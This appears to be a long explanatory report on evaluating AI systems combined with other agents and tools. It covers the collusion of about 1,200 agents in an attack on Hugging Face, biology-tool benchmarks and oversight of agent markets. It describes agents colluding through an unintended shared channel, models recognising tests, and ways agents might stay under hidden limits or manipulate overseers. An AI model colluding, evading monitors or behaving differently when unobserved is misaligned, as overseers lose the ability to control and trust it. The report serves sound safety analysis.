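|---|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many | About 1,200 used the message board |
| It can succeed even if some refuse | A single refusal ruins it | One agent refused to join the attack, and the rest continued |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | They have different histories or opposing aims | About 95% ran on the same model, and all took the same kind of test |
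| They deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do | They act once and mostly unseen | They exchanged messages on a shared board for days |
| They all know about these conditions | Many of them do not | Any agent that found the board could read what the others were doing |

Only the number of agents should have made collusion harder, but they colluded anyway. A larger group makes collusion harder when everyone has to agree, but when a few willing agents are enough, a larger group is more likely to contain them. More agents also meant more attempts, and any agent that succeeded could share its method with all the others.

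This suggests that the second condition matters most. A developer who wants to make a system safer by adding components has to arrange it so that one honest component can stop a dangerous action. Ten critics provide strong protection if a plan needs approval from all of them, but very little if it needs approval from only one. However, ten critics who can each block a plan will also block more harmless plans than a single critic would. If each wrongly rejects 5% of harmless plans, independently of the others, only about 60% of harmless plans will pass all ten.

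None of this helps if the components can get round the critics, so the developer also has to know every way the components can affect one another. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents but gave all of them access to a service in which they could leave traces. A list of each agent's intended tools would not have shown that the agents could also communicate through this service. Giving each agent its own copy of the service would have removed that channel, whatever the agents were inclined to do. Drexler's argument is strongest where a developer can impose such limits from outside, because these limits do not depend on predicting how a model will behave.

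A travel company with a fixed set of tools can come close to meeting these conditions. It knows which services exchange data, it can write down most of the rules that connect them, and it can require a person to approve every payment. The conditions are much harder to meet when users connect tools and agents that no one has seen together, or in an open network that might produce patchwork AGI. Nobody there has the full list of components, so nobody can run closure on it or make sure every dangerous action is checked.

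A developer can check some of the conditions by reading the design, including which components can write to the same place and whose approval an action needs. But the design doesn't show whether two models share blind spots or whether one will give in to pressure from the other, so someone has to run them together to find out.

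## Testing a model together with its tools

Several research groups have run such tests in biology, where a language model with the right specialised system could help someone design a medicine or a more dangerous virus. Biologists already use large models trained on proteins, DNA or measurements of cells. The way a biological model connects to the language model affects what a tester can learn about the combination.

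### Four ways to join the models

In *AI for Biologists*, Cai and colleagues describe four ways to bring biological data or a biological model into a system built on a language model. Each gives the language model something different, and each leaves a tester with something different to examine:

| Method | What the language model receives | What a tester can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The biological model's output, whenever the language model requests it | The request and the reply |
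| Training data | Biological measurements written as text, during training only | Only the finished model |
| Encoder | Long lists of numbers that represent a DNA or protein sequence | Results with the biological model removed or replaced |
| Verifier | A score for each of its answers, during training only | Whether it has learned the verifier's mistakes |

The chess system Queen, which gave a language model access to an engine's internal representation of the board, is close to the encoder method.

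BioReason, which applies the encoder method to biology, shows how much the choice of test questions matters. One set of questions described a gene in words and asked which disease a change in it would cause. The language model alone got 90% right, and adding a biological model made little difference. Another set gave the DNA sequence and asked whether a change was harmful. The language model alone got 49% right, compared with 61% when combined with one biological model and 80% with another, Evo 2. Someone who used only the first set would have concluded that biological models add almost nothing.

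A correct answer doesn't prove that the agent used its tool properly. Cai and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the gene behind a genetic variant linked to cholesterol. It named the gene that experiments support and cited a score from AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA. But AlphaGenome had given two other genes higher scores. A test that marked only final answers would have counted this as a success for the agent and AlphaGenome together. To catch such cases, testers have to compare the answer with what the tool returned.

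### ABLE

Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, tested whether language models can use specialised protein-design tools. This is a different team from the one behind *AI for Biologists*. The benchmark follows a project to redesign a virus protein, and the team withheld the name of the virus and the aim of the redesign. In one task, the model plans the whole project. Eight more tasks cover the steps of carrying it out, such as finding information, choosing tools, running them and interpreting the results. For each step, the model receives the correct answers to earlier steps if it needs them, so its mistakes don't carry over to later steps.

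Seven of the 15 models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, refused every task. They included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were among the strongest models of 2025. ABLE therefore does not measure what the seven could do without their safeguards.

The other eight varied widely. The table gives average scores over ten runs, from 0 to 1, for five of them and for 11 human experts on the three tasks the experts attempted:

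| | Planning the project | Running the design tool | Choosing the best designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the highest planning score and the lowest score for running the tool. Most of the eight models could name a suitable tool, including several that could hardly use one. A tester who only asked the models questions about protein design would have badly misjudged what some of them could do with the tools.

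The high planning scores are also less impressive than they look. They cover only the main steps, and every model did much worse at including the necessary details. The experts had only one hour to write their plans. No model averaged more than 0.30 when asked to devise a strategy for the design itself.

DeepSeek, by contrast, scored low because it often stopped before calling any tool. When it kept going, it averaged 0.97 with the design tool, though this seems to rest on only about three runs. If that average is representative, a small change to the surrounding software, such as a prompt to continue, could turn a weak combination into a strong one. A developer might make that change for ordinary reasons without expecting it to affect biological risk.

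To estimate a model's chance of completing the whole project, the ABLE team suggests multiplying its success rates on the eight steps, counting only full marks as success. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to succeed at least once on every step:

$$1 \times 1 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 1 \times 0.5 \times 1 \times 0.6 = 0.027$$

Multiplying one model's success rates on the individual steps predicts that it would complete the whole project in about one attempt in 37. For every other model the product is zero, but ten runs are too few to prove that a model can't do a step, since a model with a 25% chance of success would fail all ten about 6% of the time. The product is also only a forecast, because no model attempted the project from start to finish. In a full attempt, early mistakes might spoil later steps, or the model might notice and correct them.

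All 15 models date from 2025, and their successors include GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5. There are few newer results on ABLE. In April 2026 SecureBio, whose researchers built the benchmark, tested GPT-5.5 before its release. The model refused so often that the testers could conclude little about its ability. In every run of the planning task, GPT-5.5 said it would not help, but it often went on to offer an alternative plan that met many of the original criteria. Counting refusals alone would therefore have overestimated the protection they gave.

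According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than any earlier model on every ABLE task it attempted, but it refused to do the top-level planning.

### How much the tools add

ABLE has no version without tools, so it can't show how much the tools add. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, with and without tools. It scored how hazardous each model's proposed protein changes were, using other researchers' existing laboratory measurements. A score of zero is the average of all the measured changes, and one unit is one standard deviation.

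Tools raised the models' average score from 0.36 to 0.48. The share of proposals that fell in the most hazardous tenth rose from 21.4% to 23.5%. Two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored slightly lower with tools than without, so the average gain would have been a poor forecast for them.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because the models with tools also had up to four rounds to revise their proposals. Wang and colleagues ran a version with the extra rounds but no tools, and found its results too noisy to separate the two effects. The largest gain, for Claude Fable 5, is based on the 3 cases out of 90 that it didn't refuse.

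Models that did worse without tools tended to gain more from them. This fits the idea that a tool helps most where a model is weak, but chance could produce part of this pattern. A model that happened to do badly when tested without tools would probably do better in the second test even if the tools didn't help.

### When a person is part of the combination

In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three computer-based biology tasks. But worries about misuse often concern a beginner using an AI system, and a beginner may not get the system to do everything it can.

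Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Accuracy was about 5% for novices without models and just over 17% for those with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. The study describes the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On three of the four benchmarks with results from experts, the novices with models beat the experts, who had only the internet.

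The models often did even better without the novices:

| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25% | 49% |
| LAB-Bench (general laboratory research) | 42% | 61% |
| Human pathogens | 41% | 41% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 11% on average, 21% for the best |

In the first two rows, the combination performed well below its best component. Comparing the novices only with other novices would have shown a large benefit but missed this loss, and testing only the models would have overestimated what the novices could do with them.

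Humanity's Last Exam seems to be an exception, since the novices did better than even the best model. But a few participants found its questions online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early. The novices' advantage there may therefore have little to do with teamwork.

The study suggests one reason for the losses elsewhere. Most participants tried to check the models' answers but knew too little biology to do it well, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring helped on questions the models were good at, but it would be a poor rule for tasks on which the models are usually wrong.

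Work in a real laboratory gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks without human guidance, using either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Of those with models, 5.2% completed a core set of three tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

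Before seeing these results, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. The combination was a surprise only because it achieved less than they expected. They had thought that models would more than double the success rate and that the tasks would be easier than they were.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Novices with models also tended to get further before getting stuck.

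Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video shows physical skills better than text does. If the novices were limited mainly by a lack of hands-on skill, better answers from a model would have helped only a little. The trial used models from mid-2025, and the researchers warn that it may not predict the effect of newer models or of systems that automate laboratory work. Automation could make up for the novices' lack of hands-on skill.

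### Allowing for tools that do not exist yet

Testers can give a model the best tools available today, which should reveal most of what those tools add. But someone may build a better tool next month, and a thief who stole the model could connect it to tools its developer had never considered. Testers can allow for this with a safety margin, by acting somewhat before the model reaches the level they consider dangerous.

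In March 2024 METR, formerly called ARC Evals, tried to estimate how large this margin should be. It ran versions of GPT-4 as agents on 195 fairly easy tasks:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions | 5% |
| GPT-4 after that training | 30% |
| The same model with better tools, better prompts and a method for choosing among eight possible actions | 38% |

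OpenAI's own training raised the model's score substantially. METR's further work added only 8 points, which could have been due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model's ability dramatically once the developer has trained it well, though it still expected considerable room for improvement.

Later evidence suggests that a margin of 8 points would often be too small. Pimpale and colleagues found that better software added about 29 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a bug-fixing test. The two gains aren't directly comparable because the tasks were different, but a tester who had allowed for 8 points would have badly underestimated that model. Expressing the margin as a compute-equivalent gain would make it easier to compare across tests, but the tester would still have to guess how much future tools will add.

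A safety margin can cover gradual improvements to prompts, software and familiar tools, but probably not a tool that supplies a skill the model lacks. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, is rated roughly 1,550 points above Gemini 4 Carbon, a larger gap than any sensible margin on a language model's chess rating would have covered.

Testers can calculate how much a model's chance of success would rise if future tools made the hardest steps reliable. In ABLE, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded only 30% of the time on each of its two weakest steps. If both steps became reliable and nothing else changed, its estimated chance of completing the project would rise from 2.7% to 30%. Testers can do this calculation without knowing what the tools would be, but they need a correct list of the steps, and they would miss the effect of a tool that made most of those steps unnecessary.

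Developers can also retest a model whenever its tools change. This would catch an unexpectedly powerful new tool, as long as the developer knew about it. Developers can't test every model with every tool, but forecasts like those of Ge and colleagues for untested pairings could help them choose which to test first. Such forecasts wouldn't cover a new kind of specialised system, though, because it would be missing from the data. Retesting helps less when people have already downloaded a model, because its developer can no longer withdraw it.

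### What developers report

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the models' tests and risks, reports that they had the strongest overall cybersecurity results of any models the company had released. The tests included ExploitGym, the benchmark from the Hugging Face incident. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests revealed something about its models that its earlier assessments had missed.

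For its announcement *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source tools for designing proteins and had two outside organisations test the designs in laboratories. Across 12 targets, nearly 50% of the designs attached to the intended protein, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. When it announced the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model had chosen and run such tools itself, recovered from failures, and produced strong candidates for drug development for 9 of 14 targets.

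These results suggest that the failures of the 2025 models in ABLE are probably not a good guide to what current models can do. The results don't show how much the language model contributed, because the typical rate comes from other people's projects. To find that out, Anthropic would have to give the same tools and targets to human specialists, or run the tools with a fixed program in place of Mythos.

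OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states, in a note added six days after publication, that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The note also mentions evidence that models can recognise tests. A developer's tests can therefore catch dangerous abilities that appear with the tools it chose, but they may miss abilities that appear only with a customer's unusual tool, and behaviour that changes once a model no longer thinks it is being tested.

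### What the EU requires

The tools a model can access can affect how strictly the EU AI Act regulates it. The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The European Commission can add other models, and must consider criteria that include how autonomous a model is and what tools it can access.

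Companies that provide such models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Most of the detail is in a code of practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

The code's safety chapter covers all three measures that testers use. Signatories agree to test models with software and tools that match how people are likely to use or misuse the models. They also agree to include a safety margin for improvements after the test, and to update their risk report if a model changes materially, for example by gaining access to more tools.

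These rules could catch a developer that tested only the bare model, or that added a powerful tool without reassessing the risks. They are less likely to catch a combination that a customer assembles from several companies' products, because each company may have tested its own model thoroughly without knowing what the customer would connect it to.

### Overseeing groups of agents

Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed that general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents, also propose ways to oversee such a network. They want agents to trade services inside a controlled market, with four layers of safeguards:

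| Layer | Examples | What it could catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market rules | Controlled links to the outside world; automatic halts; deposits | A sudden burst of activity or an attempt to use a forbidden link | Harm that builds up slowly through permitted trades |
| Standards for each agent | Resistance to manipulation; a reliable way to stop it | An agent that is unsafe alone | Safe agents that become dangerous together |
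| Monitoring | Maps of which agents work together; simulated attacks on the whole group | A group that suddenly solves much harder problems | Cooperation through an unmonitored channel |
| Regulation | Legal liability; compulsory insurance | Owners who neglect known risks | A new kind of harm, until it has happened |

The automatic halts resemble those on stock exchanges. A rapid rise in transactions, or in the number of new tools that agents create, could trigger anything from higher fees for a few agents to a pause for the whole market. Agents might learn the limits and stay just below them, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest hiding and changing them. Agents that take on high-risk work would pay a deposit and lose it if an independent AI overseer found they had acted maliciously or negligently. Each agent would also have an identity tied to a legal owner, so investigators could trace harm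 to someone responsible.

Monitoring is the safeguard most directly aimed at unexpected combinations of capabilities. Overseers would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and look for clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information and stay together. They would also need up-to-date scores for each agent tested alone, or they could mistake an upgrade to one agent for a new ability of the group.

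But monitoring only works on channels overseers know about, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a service meant for downloading software. Agents might also manipulate their human overseers, or make more transactions than the overseers can keep up with.

Tomašev and colleagues expect every layer to fail sometimes, and rely on the layers failing in different cases. But several safeguards would depend on the same central infrastructure, such as the register of identities and the transaction log. A person or group of agents that took control of that infrastructure could disable several layers at once.

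Many of these measures don't exist yet. The most basic one, separating the market from the outside world, also conflicts with the market's purpose. Agents are useful because they can send messages, spend money and change things, and every link that lets them do so is also a possible way out. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend starting with narrow, well-defined uses and trying several designs before anyone connects agents on a large scale.
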